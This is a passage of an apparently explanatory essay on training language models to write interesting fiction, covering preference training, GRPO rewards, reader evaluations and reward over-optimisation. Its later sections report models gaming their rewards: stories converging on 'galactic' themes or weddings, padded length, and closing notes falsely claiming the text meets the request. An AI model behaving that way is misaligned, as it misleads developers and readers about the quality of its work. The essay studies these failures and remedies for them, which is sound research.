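The pairs stay fixed during this kind of training, so the model gets no reward for new texts that exploit a fault in the score. But the method can reduce variety, because it teaches a model to write what readers chose even when the choice was ordinary. *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) proposes correcting this by multiplying each pair's loss by a measure of how different the chosen text is from other answers to the same prompt. A pair whose chosen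 text has an average distance of 0.6 from the other answers then counts three times as much as one whose chosen text has a distance of 0.2.

*Creative Preference Optimization* credits that method with increasing diversity at little cost to quality, and replaces the single distance with a weighted sum:

weight = λ₁ × diversity + λ₂ × novelty + λ₃ × surprise + λ₄ × quality

All four scores describe the chosen answer. Surprise, for example, is the answer's perplexity under another language model, and quality is the score from an existing reward model. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on 42,058 pairs from a collection of more than 200,000 human responses and ratings. The responses came from over 30 psychological tests of creativity, such as thinking of metaphors or unusual uses for objects, and at least two people rated each response.

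A weighted sum can reward nonsense, but it is safer here because it changes only how much the model learns from a pair. Human ratings still determine which answer wins, so surprising nonsense is rewarded only if raters preferred it to another answer.

Preference pairs can also come from a search. After each round of experiments, Materzok labelled plot steps with high average values as chosen and those with low ones as rejected, then trained the small model on these pairs with a method related to DPO. After two rounds of training, the search reached a 20% improvement in the value model's score 1.9 times as fast, but the best score it found rose only slightly, from an average of 0.638 to 0.646.

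### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes texts, the developer scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The updated model then writes more texts, and the cycle repeats. This is usually the strongest of the four methods, because repeated updates can lead the model to high-scoring text that no reader has judged and that the original model would hardly ever have written.

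Most of the recent systems use group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model writes several texts for the same prompt, and each text's advantage is

A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training raises the probability of texts with positive advantages and lowers that of the others.

*Rewarding Creativity* used GRPO to train RLCS, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that continues a story from an outline, character profiles and the plot so far. Its generative reward model compares two stories instead of scoring one, so the researchers pick one story at random from each group as a reference. Every other story gets +1 if the reward model prefers it to the reference and −1 if not. This reward is coarse because, if the reference is the worst story in the group, the best and the second-worst both get +1.

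The RLCS training also keeps likelihood in the objective, but in a different way from the KL penalty. Alongside optimising the reward, it trains the model to assign higher probability to about 5,000 excerpts from published novels. This pulls the model towards human writing rather than towards its own earlier output.

*POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) adds a human story to each group of model-written stories. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on prompts derived from 1,388 published short stories. For each prompt, the model writes five stories, and a judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, scores them along with the published story. The average and standard deviation used to calculate advantages come from the model's five stories alone, and the human story's advantage is multiplied by up to 0.4. If the five stories average 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a human story that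 scores 0.60 has an advantage of 0.4 × (0.60 − 0.40) ÷ 0.05 = 1.6 at the maximum multiplier.

The human story gives the model a better example to learn from when its own stories all score about the same. Training took about 48 hours on four processors and cost just under $500, including the fees for using the judge.

### Adding, multiplying and gating

A text must usually do more than interest its reader. It should also make sense, follow the prompt and stay near the right length. A developer can combine interest with such requirements by adding the scores, multiplying them, or using a gate that counts interest only in acceptable text:

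sum = w × interest + (1 − w) × quality

product = interest × quality

gate = interest if quality is at least T, otherwise 0

The table applies these rules to four texts with invented scores.

| Text | Interest | Quality | Sum (w = ½) | Product | Gate (T = 0.4) | Gate (T = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original but clumsy | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Polished and fairly fresh | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
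| Nonsense | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Flawless but dull | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The sum gives nonsense and the polished text the same score. The product separates them but still ranks nonsense above the dull text. The gate rules out nonsense, but the clumsy original text comes first or joint last depending on where the developer sets T. A gate also gives the model no reward for improving quality beyond the threshold.

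With GRPO, a sum can fail in another way, because only how a text's score compares with its group's average matters. Suppose three texts score 9, 8 and 2 for writing, and the second breaks the word limit. If the developer deducts 1 point for this, its score of 7 is still above the new average of 6, so training makes it more likely. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calculates the penalty separately for each group, so that every text that breaks a rule ends up below the average. In this example, a penalty of 4 reduces the second text's score to 4, below the new average of 5. *RLMR* discards any group in which every text breaks a rule, because it contains no good example to learn from.

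Training Qwen2.5-32B on writing quality alone lowered its accuracy on an instruction-following test from 83.4% to 80.4%, while the proposed method raised it to 86.7%.

*ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used a strict gate for mathematics. A correct solution gets a bonus equal to 1 minus its similarity to the most similar earlier solution, and a wrong one gets no bonus, however unusual it is. Across six sets of problems, the bonus raised a small model's accuracy by 4.0 percentage points and the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts by 4.2 points. The gate works well here because a program can check the answer. In fiction, deciding whether a text is acceptable takes judgement, and a model can learn to produce bad text that passes the gate.

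The POLARIS reward uses all three methods. The judge model awards up to 100 points for merits such as voice and character, and deducts up to 151 for faults such as predictability and incoherence. A gate removes any positive reward from badly malformed output. The total is then multiplied by the square root of the story's length divided by its target length, so a story at a quarter of the target keeps half its reward. The researchers added this factor because short stories give the judge less text in which to find faults. It also shrinks negative totals, so a bad story can lose fewer points if it is short, although a separate penalty for missing the target length counteracts this.

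In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) multiply six scores to get a reward. They use GRPO to train one copy of Qwen3-8B to write a short hint, called a primer, for each prompt. A second, unchanged copy then answers the prompt using the primer. For a prompt about what a time traveller notices first, one primer suggested an object that should not exist in that era, and the answer described an obsidian tablet with strands of glowing metal in its cracks.

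One of the six scores combines novelty with a soft gate for quality:

score = distance from the model's usual answers × σ(q + 5)

Here q is a reward model's score for the answer. The second factor is 0.12 when q is −7, 0.50 when it is −5 and 0.88 when it is −3, so a gain in quality raises the factor most near the threshold. The other scores measure how much the answers differ, how much the primers differ, and how highly a judge model rates the primer. Halving any one score halves the reward, so a primer can't earn a high reward by producing varied but terrible answers.

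Multiplying quality by diversity reduces such trade-offs but does not prevent them. Albalak and colleagues adapted Chung and colleagues' idea to GRPO and trained the answering model itself to maximise this product. When they also rewarded distance from the model's usual answers, diversity rose from 26 to 34 on a 100-point scale, but quality fell from 87.5 to 77.3.

### Gains that readers confirmed

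Two of the storytelling systems have detailed comparisons by human readers. The table counts a tie as half a win for each side.

| System | Compared with | Human judges | Share won |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCS | The same model before reinforcement learning | Annotators, 300 prompts | 77% |
| RLCS | A version trained with an ordinary reward model | Annotators, 300 prompts | 73% |
| RLCS | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Annotators, 300 prompts | 67% |
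| POLARIS | Qwen3.5-9B, its starting point | Two annotators, blind | 67.5% |
| POLARIS | Qwen3.5-27B, a model three times the size | Two annotators, blind | 51% |

The RLCS results are the strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can produce stories people prefer, although *Rewarding Creativity* does not say how many annotators took part or whether they knew which system had written each story. Beating the system trained with an ordinary reward model was not a demanding test, because that reward model agreed with professional screenwriters on only 54.1% of test pairs, little better than guessing, compared with 68.3% for the generative reward model. Fein and colleagues also trained a reward model to output scores, and it reached 78% on Reddit votes, which suggests that the weak result reflects this particular model or its data rather than the general approach. The win over Gemini 2.5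 Pro is more impressive, but RLCS had trained on published novels for this task, while Gemini is a general-purpose model.

The POLARIS study is small. The 60 texts appear to cover 20 prompts with one text from each of three models, which would give 40 comparisons against each rival. Given the margin of error, the true win rate against the starting model is between 55% and 80%, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain. Some of the prompts weren't for stories, and one text that both annotators rated highly was the background section for a research project on supermarket software.

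POLARIS also did less well with human annotators than with model judges. In a separate ranking by Gemini 3 Flash, which had also supplied the rewards, it was 134 points ahead of Qwen3.5-27B. On the usual scale for such rankings, that corresponds to winning about 68% of comparisons, whereas the human annotators did not clearly prefer either model. The two evaluations used different prompts, so the judge's bias may not explain the whole gap between their results.

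Experts preferred the output of Liao and colleagues' system in 72.75% of comparisons, on tasks ranging from fiction to advertising copy. *Creative Preference Optimization* also reports that its models beat GPT-4o and other baselines in human evaluations, but its abstract gives no margins. Its automatic evaluation is less persuasive because it measures novelty, diversity, surprise and quality, all of which the training had rewarded.

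The win rates for RLCS and POLARIS measure which texts people preferred overall, so a model could win by being more coherent or following the prompt more closely, without writing more interesting text.

### Gains that only models scored

Materzok asked people to compare plots from his search with each other, but not with ordinary output. For each of four prompts, eight people compared the plots that the value model rated highest with those it rated lowest. Of their 30 answers, 67% to 77% favoured the higher-rated plot. This suggests that the value model ranks plots in roughly the right order, but even that is uncertain, because random choices would favour the higher-rated plot in at least 20 of 30 answers about 5% of the time.

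Only language models judged whether the search produced better plots than a single attempt by Llama 3.2 3B. GPT-4o rated the search's best plots 0.59 standard deviations higher, which narrowly missed statistical significance, while OpenAI's o1 rated them 1.5 standard deviations higher. Neither judge found a significant difference between these plots and those of Llama 3.1 70B, a model 23 times the size, but with 18 prompts the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. Materzok describes the quality of the stories as modest.

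The evidence that adding human stories to the POLARIS groups helps also comes from model scores. GPT-5.4 scored the stories on the researchers' own measure of quality, which has a maximum of 108 and falls below zero when faults outweigh merits. The starting model scored 18.5, ordinary GRPO raised this to 49.7, and adding the human stories raised it to 52.1. For stories of 8,000 to 12,000 words, the gain from adding human stories was larger, from 37.7 to 44.1. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

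Models also produced all the main results for Creative Priming. Albalak and colleagues generated 64 answers to each of the 100 hand-picked NoveltyBench prompts. They discarded any answer that a judge model rated too low or that was too close to one of the original model's 64 usual answers, then counted the different ideas that remained. Creative Priming averaged 22.8 ideas, compared with 16.4 and 7.6 for the two methods that trained the answering model directly with the same reward for moving away from the usual answers.

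The comparison favours priming in one respect, because each of its 64 answers began from a different primer, whereas the other methods received the same prompt 64 times. But different primers alone do not explain the result, because only 4.5 ideas survived the filter when an untrained model wrote the primers.

The trained primers also worked with models not used in the training. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the number of different ideas in 64 answers rose from 2.8 to 28.5, and the judge's quality rating from 90.2 to 94.3. A small bias in the measure is unlikely to explain a tenfold increase in variety. The quality ratings are weaker evidence, since the judge gave the obsidian tablet 100 and the original model's description of a shimmering sky 98, a difference too small to show which one a reader would rather keep reading.

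## How optimising the measure makes text strange

Few readers would care that the obsidian tablet scored two points more than the shimmering sky, but an optimiser acts on any difference in score, even one caused by error. Over-optimisation means optimising a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality one wants, so far that the score keeps rising while the quality falls. It has produced some of the oddest text to come from language models.

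### Selecting for errors

Suppose that a text's score is its true quality plus an error. The highest-scoring of 64 texts is probably better than average, but its error is probably flattering too, because both raise the score. If quality and error are independent and follow bell curves, then

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation, and both quality and score count from the average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use this formula to explain part of what goes wrong.

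If a score has a correlation of 0.5 with quality, the fraction in the formula is the square of that, 0.25. Measured in standard deviations of quality, the highest-scoring of 64 texts will score about 4.7 above average, of which only 1.2 is quality and 3.5 is error. The chosen text will still be better than average about nine times in ten, but a developer who treated the whole score as quality would expect four times the improvement that readers get.

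Stricter selection still helps here. Choosing from 1,024 texts instead of 64 raises the expected quality from 1.2 to 1.6. If errors were always like this, a higher score would mean a better text, though the improvement would be smaller than it seemed.

But a reward model's errors can be larger on some texts than on others. It learns from texts that people have judged, and its scores for text unlike any of them have never been corrected. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may infer that longer is better without limit. It may also treat length as a cause of quality. Good stories may run long because their writers had more to tell, but the model could then reward padding a thin story, which doesn't improve it.

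The table shows how rare, large errors change the result. The middle column repeats the example above. In the last column, one text in a thousand is a glitch that gets the highest score, although its quality is three standard deviations below average.

| Texts to choose from | Expected quality, ordinary errors | Expected quality, with rare glitches |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
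| 64 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 256 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 1,024 | 1.6 | −1.3 |

The glitch almost never turns up among four texts, and the two columns agree. It usually turns up among 1,024, and whenever it does, it gets the highest score. A developer who tested the score on a few hundred ordinary texts would probably never have seen the glitch.

### The rise and fall

Gao and colleagues measured this effect on language models. Having people judge every text would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 models against a small reward model and checked the results with the large one. As optimisation continued, the small model's score kept rising, but the large one's rose and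 then fell.

They described the large model's score with two formulas. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. Then

best-of-n: R = d (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d (α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model and the method. Roughly speaking, α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β how quickly the errors catch up. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the peak comes at d = 2, which means choosing from about 150 texts. Choosing from 60,000 would lose about a third of the gain. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to data for up to 1,000 texts and then confirmed it with up to 60,000, which is a much better test than fitting a curve to results already in hand.

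Larger reward models and more data both reduced the damage, though a reward model trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger writing model gained less from optimisation because it was better to begin with, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance from the original model. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model than best-of-n did for the same gain, so KL divergence, which measures that distance, can't be used to compare how much harm two methods have done.

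These curves are dated, and they came from general instructions rather than stories. They also leave out errors made by the judges. The large reward model defined quality, so the experiment could not show what happens when judges choose texts that only seem good. A developer working with real readers has to worry about that error as well as the one the curves measure.

Training directly on preference pairs doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's choices and found that the formula used for reinforcement learning also fits this kind of training. Correcting for length did not stop quality from falling and may have made the fall worse.

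### Reversed signs, weddings and bad spelling

One of the earliest cases came from a bug. In 2019 OpenAI researchers were training GPT-2 to continue texts in ways that people rated highly, when a code change reversed the sign of the reward and training began to favour the text people rated lowest. The raters' instructions told them to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. According to OpenAI's account, the same bug reversed the KL penalty, and the text stayed fluent.

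The reward measured roughly the right thing but the code maximised the opposite, so this was not strictly over-optimisation. It still shows how thoroughly training can optimise for a score, and that the lowest-scoring text need not be gibberish.

The best-known case of real over-optimisation is also the least well documented. Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI at the time, described it to another researcher, who later published an account online and warned that it only roughly matched what Christiano had said. In this account, OpenAI accidentally over-optimised a GPT model against a reward for positive sentiment, and the model's stories all ended up at a wedding party, whatever opening it was given. The plot usually led there plausibly, but at least once the model ended the story, inserted a section break and started an unrelated one about a wedding. The team tried only openings from a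 collection of fiction, and as far as Christiano knew, OpenAI did not investigate further.

A comment on the published version offers a likely explanation. A weak sentiment model may classify weddings as positive with more confidence than other happy events. A reunion might turn sour, so a story about one scores slightly lower, and strong enough optimisation will push the text towards weddings even when the difference is small.

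OpenAI also published summaries of Reddit posts asking for advice, written by a model that it had over-optimised against a reward model for good summaries. Nearly all of them followed one template, with misspellings such as "postponees" and a closing "pls halp". They compressed the posts fairly well, but the people who rated summaries for OpenAI can't have wanted them written this way.

### Answers that praise themselves

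Later reward models were better, and the faults became harder to spot. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two faults in writing models trained with ordinary reward models. The text gets longer, and it ends with a long note explaining how perfectly it meets the user's request, even when it doesn't. If the story about the shrinking mayor ended with a paragraph on its bold use of surprise, a reward model might well score it higher, although readers would think less of it.

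They blamed reward models that output a single number, and replaced theirs with a generative reward model that writes principles for judging each pair of texts before scoring the texts. They then trained the writing model much as *Rewarding Creativity* trained RLCS.

Jia and colleagues report steadier gains from this than from an ordinary reward model, and much better resistance to exploitation. However, in the main comparison, they measure those gains with yet another reward model. They also used an ordinary reward model to choose the examples for the new one, keeping the pairs in which the winner had a high score and a large lead. This removes careless judgements, but it also removes the cases where readers were right and the ordinary reward model was wrong, which are the most useful for training a replacement.

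### Two hundred steps towards "galactic"

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed case so far involving stories. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which had already been post-trained, against the reward model that Fein and colleagues had built from Reddit votes. At each of 200 steps, Qwen wrote 16 stories for each of 32 prompts, or just over 100,000 stories in all.

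The reward kept rising throughout training. To check whether the stories were improving, the researchers tested the model at intervals on EQ-Bench Creative Writing, an outside benchmark that scores 96 stories on 22 criteria and converts the result to a scale from 0 to 100. The model's score peaked at 58.9 and fell to 54.8 by the last step.

A judge model, GLM 5.2, scores the benchmark, so the fall depends on how one model rates stories that were optimised for a different model's ratings. Word counts are harder to dispute, and by the end of training almost all of the trained model's stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The share of its private reasoning that mentioned r/WritingPrompts, the forum the prompts came from, rose from 1% to 59%, although the reward model never saw the reasoning.

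Baldo and colleagues don't explain why the word was "galactic". The voters in Fein and colleagues' data may have liked science fiction. But a reward model that scores one story at a time can't account for the previous thousand also being set in space. If a galactic war raises each story's score slightly, the generator scores higher by putting one in every story.

In a parallel run, GLM 5.2 read samples of the stories during training and looked for faults that the reward model seemed to reward. The table lists all 15 faults and the step at which the researchers' system first accepted each one.

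| Step | Fault |
|---|---|
| 10 | Dialogue that sounds profound but goes in circles or contradicts itself |
| 15 | Garbled fragments, including malformed words and stray non-English characters |
| 25 | Far more length than the prompt needs |
| 30 | Length filled with repeats of the same confrontation |
| 40 | Stakes that swell to a cosmic scale |
| 50 | Sentimental epilogues after the story is over |
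| 55 | Characters who lecture one another on philosophy |
| 85 | A whole society that serves as a metaphor for one emotion |
| 90 | A line from the prompt, repeated as a refrain |
| 95 | Opponents who give in after one short speech |
| 100 | A personal story that becomes the history of a worldwide movement |
| 110 | Characters whose names change partway through |
| 135 | A twist that turns the hero's guilty act into a noble one |
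| 175 | System logs and official documents in the middle of the story |
| 180 | One revelation after another, without a pause |

In one of the cosmic stories, a sheep turns out to be holding the world together and preventing the destruction of a continent.

Several of these look like exaggerations of things readers enjoy, such as the twists that won votes on Reddit. One twist can make a story work, but if a model has learned only that twists are good, nothing it has learned limits how many it adds. Length is more surprising, because Fein and colleagues had balanced their training data for it. But that data consisted of stories people had posted, and balancing it evidently did not prevent a model from raising its score by writing longer and longer stories.

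### Nonsense that sounds literary

The German researcher Christoph Heilig found that a judge model can rate nonsense highly even before anyone optimises text to raise its scores. *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, an AFP story published in The Star in March 2026, described his tests of OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. His research had not yet been peer reviewed.

Heilig took a plain text about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera, and made increasingly far-fetched versions of it by adding elements such as bodily references, film noir atmosphere and technical jargon. He then asked the models to rate the literary quality of each version out of 10. Over many repeated tests, the models consistently gave higher ratings to nonsense, even with reasoning turned on. They gave a high rating to one of the most extreme versions, which began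 "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash". When Heilig added nonsense to an argument, it could also raise or lower the models' assessment of that argument.

Heilig had published a similar experiment in August 2025. He later noticed GPT describing some of his test phrases as a literary experiment, and suspected that OpenAI had trained it to recognise them. If so, anyone who repeats the test needs new phrases. Heilig also warned that developers increasingly use models to judge other models' output, so a preference like this could pass from one version to the next.

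Henry Shevlin, of the University of Cambridge, agreed that the effect could bypass a model's judgement and leave automated processes open to exploitation, such as the review of submissions by models at academic journals. But he was not sure that people are very different, since almost every form of intelligence has blind spots. Grand vocabulary can make people feel that they have understood something, which supports his doubt. Showing Heilig's sentences to readers would test whether they respond as the models do.

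*What is Good?* (2026) seems to provide contrary evidence. It took literary passages, removed one feature at a time and recorded how far a judge model's score fell, mostly using a DeepSeek model. Simplifying the vocabulary made little difference. Damaging the sentence structure lowered the score more than any other single change, and removing all the literary features lowered it by 5.6 points. The judge may have recognised some of the passages, which would have inflated their scores.

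Both results can be true. Heilig's nonsense has the grammar of a literary sentence and lacks only meaning, so a judge that responds mainly to structure could mark down a flattened classic and still rate the haemorrhaging corpus highly. Such a judge might also pass the scrambled-words check, because scrambling destroys the grammar as well as the sense. A developer should add a harder version of the check that keeps the grammar but removes the meaning.

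### Gibberish, sameness and good oddity

"Strange" covers quite different results, and they call for different responses.

| Result | Example | How a developer can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | The cryptographic corpus; the garbled fragments at step 15 | Ask readers what the text means |
| Sameness | Wedding parties; "galactic" in almost every story | Compare many texts from different prompts |
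| Odd but good | The shrinking mayor, if readers like it | Test both understanding and interest |

Sameness, unlike gibberish, is a fault only across many texts. One story that ends at a wedding may be charming, and a reader or reward model that judges one story at a time can't detect that many others end the same way. The simplest test, which requires no theory of interest, is to count words across a model's stories. If one unusual word appears in most of its stories about unrelated subjects, something has gone wrong.

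Writing that is odd but good is the hardest to handle, because it is what the optimisation is meant to produce. It superficially resembles gibberish, since both are improbable, unlike earlier texts and likely to put some readers off. A developer who responds to nonsense by forbidding anything unusual will be back to generating the most likely text, which is dull.

### How readers could tell them apart

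A single rating won't separate the two, since a reader may rate impressive-sounding nonsense highly, or give a low rating to a good text that isn't to their taste. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), a study of Czech poetry, instead had readers rate modern and nonsense poems, by people and by AI, on separate scales that included making sense, imaginativeness, playfulness and seriousness. Readers found nonsense poems less serious than modern ones, whether a person (1.01) or an AI (1.19) had written them. Separate scales let a reader report that a poem makes no sense and is delightful, but they still rely on readers to know when they have understood something.

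A better study would test understanding directly. Readers could see the opening about the mayor and choose the real next sentence from four options. All four would mention the mayor, the office and the ducks, but three would be written to fit different openings. If the opening means nothing, readers can only guess. If 40 readers all guessed, about 10 would be right on average, and the chance of 16 or more being right would be less than 3%.

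The study should also include a decoy that is just as strange but has no sense behind it:

> The mayor came back from lunch a louder bridge. Nobody in the office mentioned it, and by four o'clock the gravel had his umbrella.

In the original, a man who has shrunk has also lost his authority, so it makes some sense that the ducks have his signature, whereas the decoy's details have no such connection. If readers like both equally, they are responding to strangeness alone, but if they clearly prefer the original, its particular oddity adds something. A third version that tells the same events plainly could show whether readers would prefer the story without the oddity.

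A text would count as odd but good if readers can predict what belongs in it, prefer it to the decoy, and would choose to read on. An average isn't enough to judge whether they would read on, because a text that only one reader in ten loves may be the most interesting thing the model has written. Some readers can also like gibberish, so this measure has to be paired with the test of whether readers can predict what belongs in the text.

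The test would still reject some good writing. Nonsense verse doesn't always lead anywhere, and a poem can please people who couldn't guess its next line. Including published nonsense written by people would show how much of it the test rejects.

### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to stop training before quality falls. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. Models trained with the penalty reached the same quality at a given distance from the original model as those trained without it, so the penalty only limited how far they moved. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on the details of their set-up.

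The reward doesn't show when to stop training. It was still rising when almost every story contained "galactic". A developer therefore has to check another measure, preferably readers' judgement, repeatedly during training. Even if training had stopped at the best moment, Baldo and colleagues' model would only have kept its peak of 58.9.

### Penalties written during training

Baldo and colleagues' own remedy, which they call Dynalize, lets training go on for longer. Every five steps, GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent stories along with their rewards, and looks for faults that the better-rewarded stories share. It can add one new penalty each time, and the system drops any penalty that no longer applies to any of the sampled stories. A smaller model checks every new story against the current list, and the reward becomes

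reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply

Suppose one story scores 12 and has three of the faults, while another scores 11 and has none. With a penalty of 0.5 per fault, their rewards are 10.5 and 11, so training now favours the second. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a lead of 0.5 would normally mean that 62% of readers prefer the higher-scoring story, and a single penalty cancels that lead.

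| Benchmark score | Reward model only | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Best point in training | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Average, steps 150–200 | 56.0 | 60.8 |
| Last step | 54.8 | 60.5 |

The run with penalties ended 1.6 points above the other run's peak, so it did better than stopping the other run early would have. But it also ended 1.6 points below its own peak, so the penalties slowed over-optimisation without ending it.

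GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and scored the benchmark, where nine of the 22 criteria measure faults, so some of the gain may come from the model learning to write stories that GLM 5.2 scores highly. The decline without penalties is more believable, because GLM 5.2 had no part in that run's training. No people judged the stories. Baldo and colleagues confirmed the benefit with two other judge models, but only in a separate experiment where a model learned to reply as a counsellor.

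Penalties may also remove good writing along with the bad. *Dracula* consists almost entirely of documents, and plenty of admired fiction uses a whole society as a metaphor. Baldo and colleagues accept that a penalised habit may be harmless in a single text and become a problem only when most texts share it, but their penalty applies to every story with the habit, including the first. A penalty that depended on how common the habit had become would make more sense. A device used in 2% of stories would then receive no penalty, and one used in 60% would receive a large one.

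In the counselling experiment, they also tried to repair the reward model itself. They trained a new one on about 30,000 of the original pairs and about 15,000 new pairs in which the losing reply showed one of the known faults. Its accuracy barely rose, from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained against it, the benchmark score again rose and then fell, and most of the faults that appeared were new. This is discouraging, but it doesn't quite test whether better data would help, because the winning replies in the new pairs were ones that the old reward model had scored in its top quarter. The new model therefore learned many of the old one's preferences.

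### Several reward models

Using several reward models should help, because a text that exploits one may not score well on the others. How much it helps depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. With the earlier score, which had a correlation of 0.5 with quality, the best of 64 texts was 1.2 standard deviations better than average. Averaging four such scores with independent errors would raise that gain to 1.8. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8 with one another, the gain would stay at about 1.2.

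Judge models seem to share mistakes. In *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry Generation* (2025), human experts gave poems by Gemma, a Google model, an average of only 1.72 for following the rules of verse, because the poems often broke them and sometimes slipped into English. The judge models all rated Gemma's poems about as highly as those by Qwen, which the experts considered by far the best, so averaging the judges' scores would not have alerted a developer to the problem.

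It is safer to combine scores that work in different ways, such as a reward model trained on readers' choices, a count of words that recur across stories, and the harder check for nonsense. Once the scores are on a common scale, taking the lowest is stricter than averaging them, because a text must then do well on every one. But each of these can be exploited too, and earlier studies cited by Baldo and colleagues found that groups of reward models reduce the problem without eliminating it.

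### Fresh readers

The remedy that deals most directly with the cause is to ask readers about the texts the model is writing now. The reward model's errors are largest there, and fresh judgements correct them where they matter. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of dividing training into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. By their formula, quality rises by

β × d × log k

If α is 1 and β is 0.5, which are invented values, a model that travels a distance of 5 in one go is past its peak, and its quality has fallen to about 1.0. Covering the same distance in four rounds would add 3.5. This is a calculation, not an experimental result, and it assumes that every round goes as well as the first. Using several rounds also would not remove the ordinary errors, so the winning text would still be worse than its score suggests.

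Readers can check a model without supplying all its training data. Comparing ten versions of the model with its starting point, at 400 judgements per version, would take 4,000 judgements, less than a tenth of the number of pairs in Fein and colleagues' training data. The readers should be new each time, because people who have read hundreds of a model's stories are no longer typical of its audience. They should also see several stories together, because someone who reads five in a row will notice the repeated galaxies.
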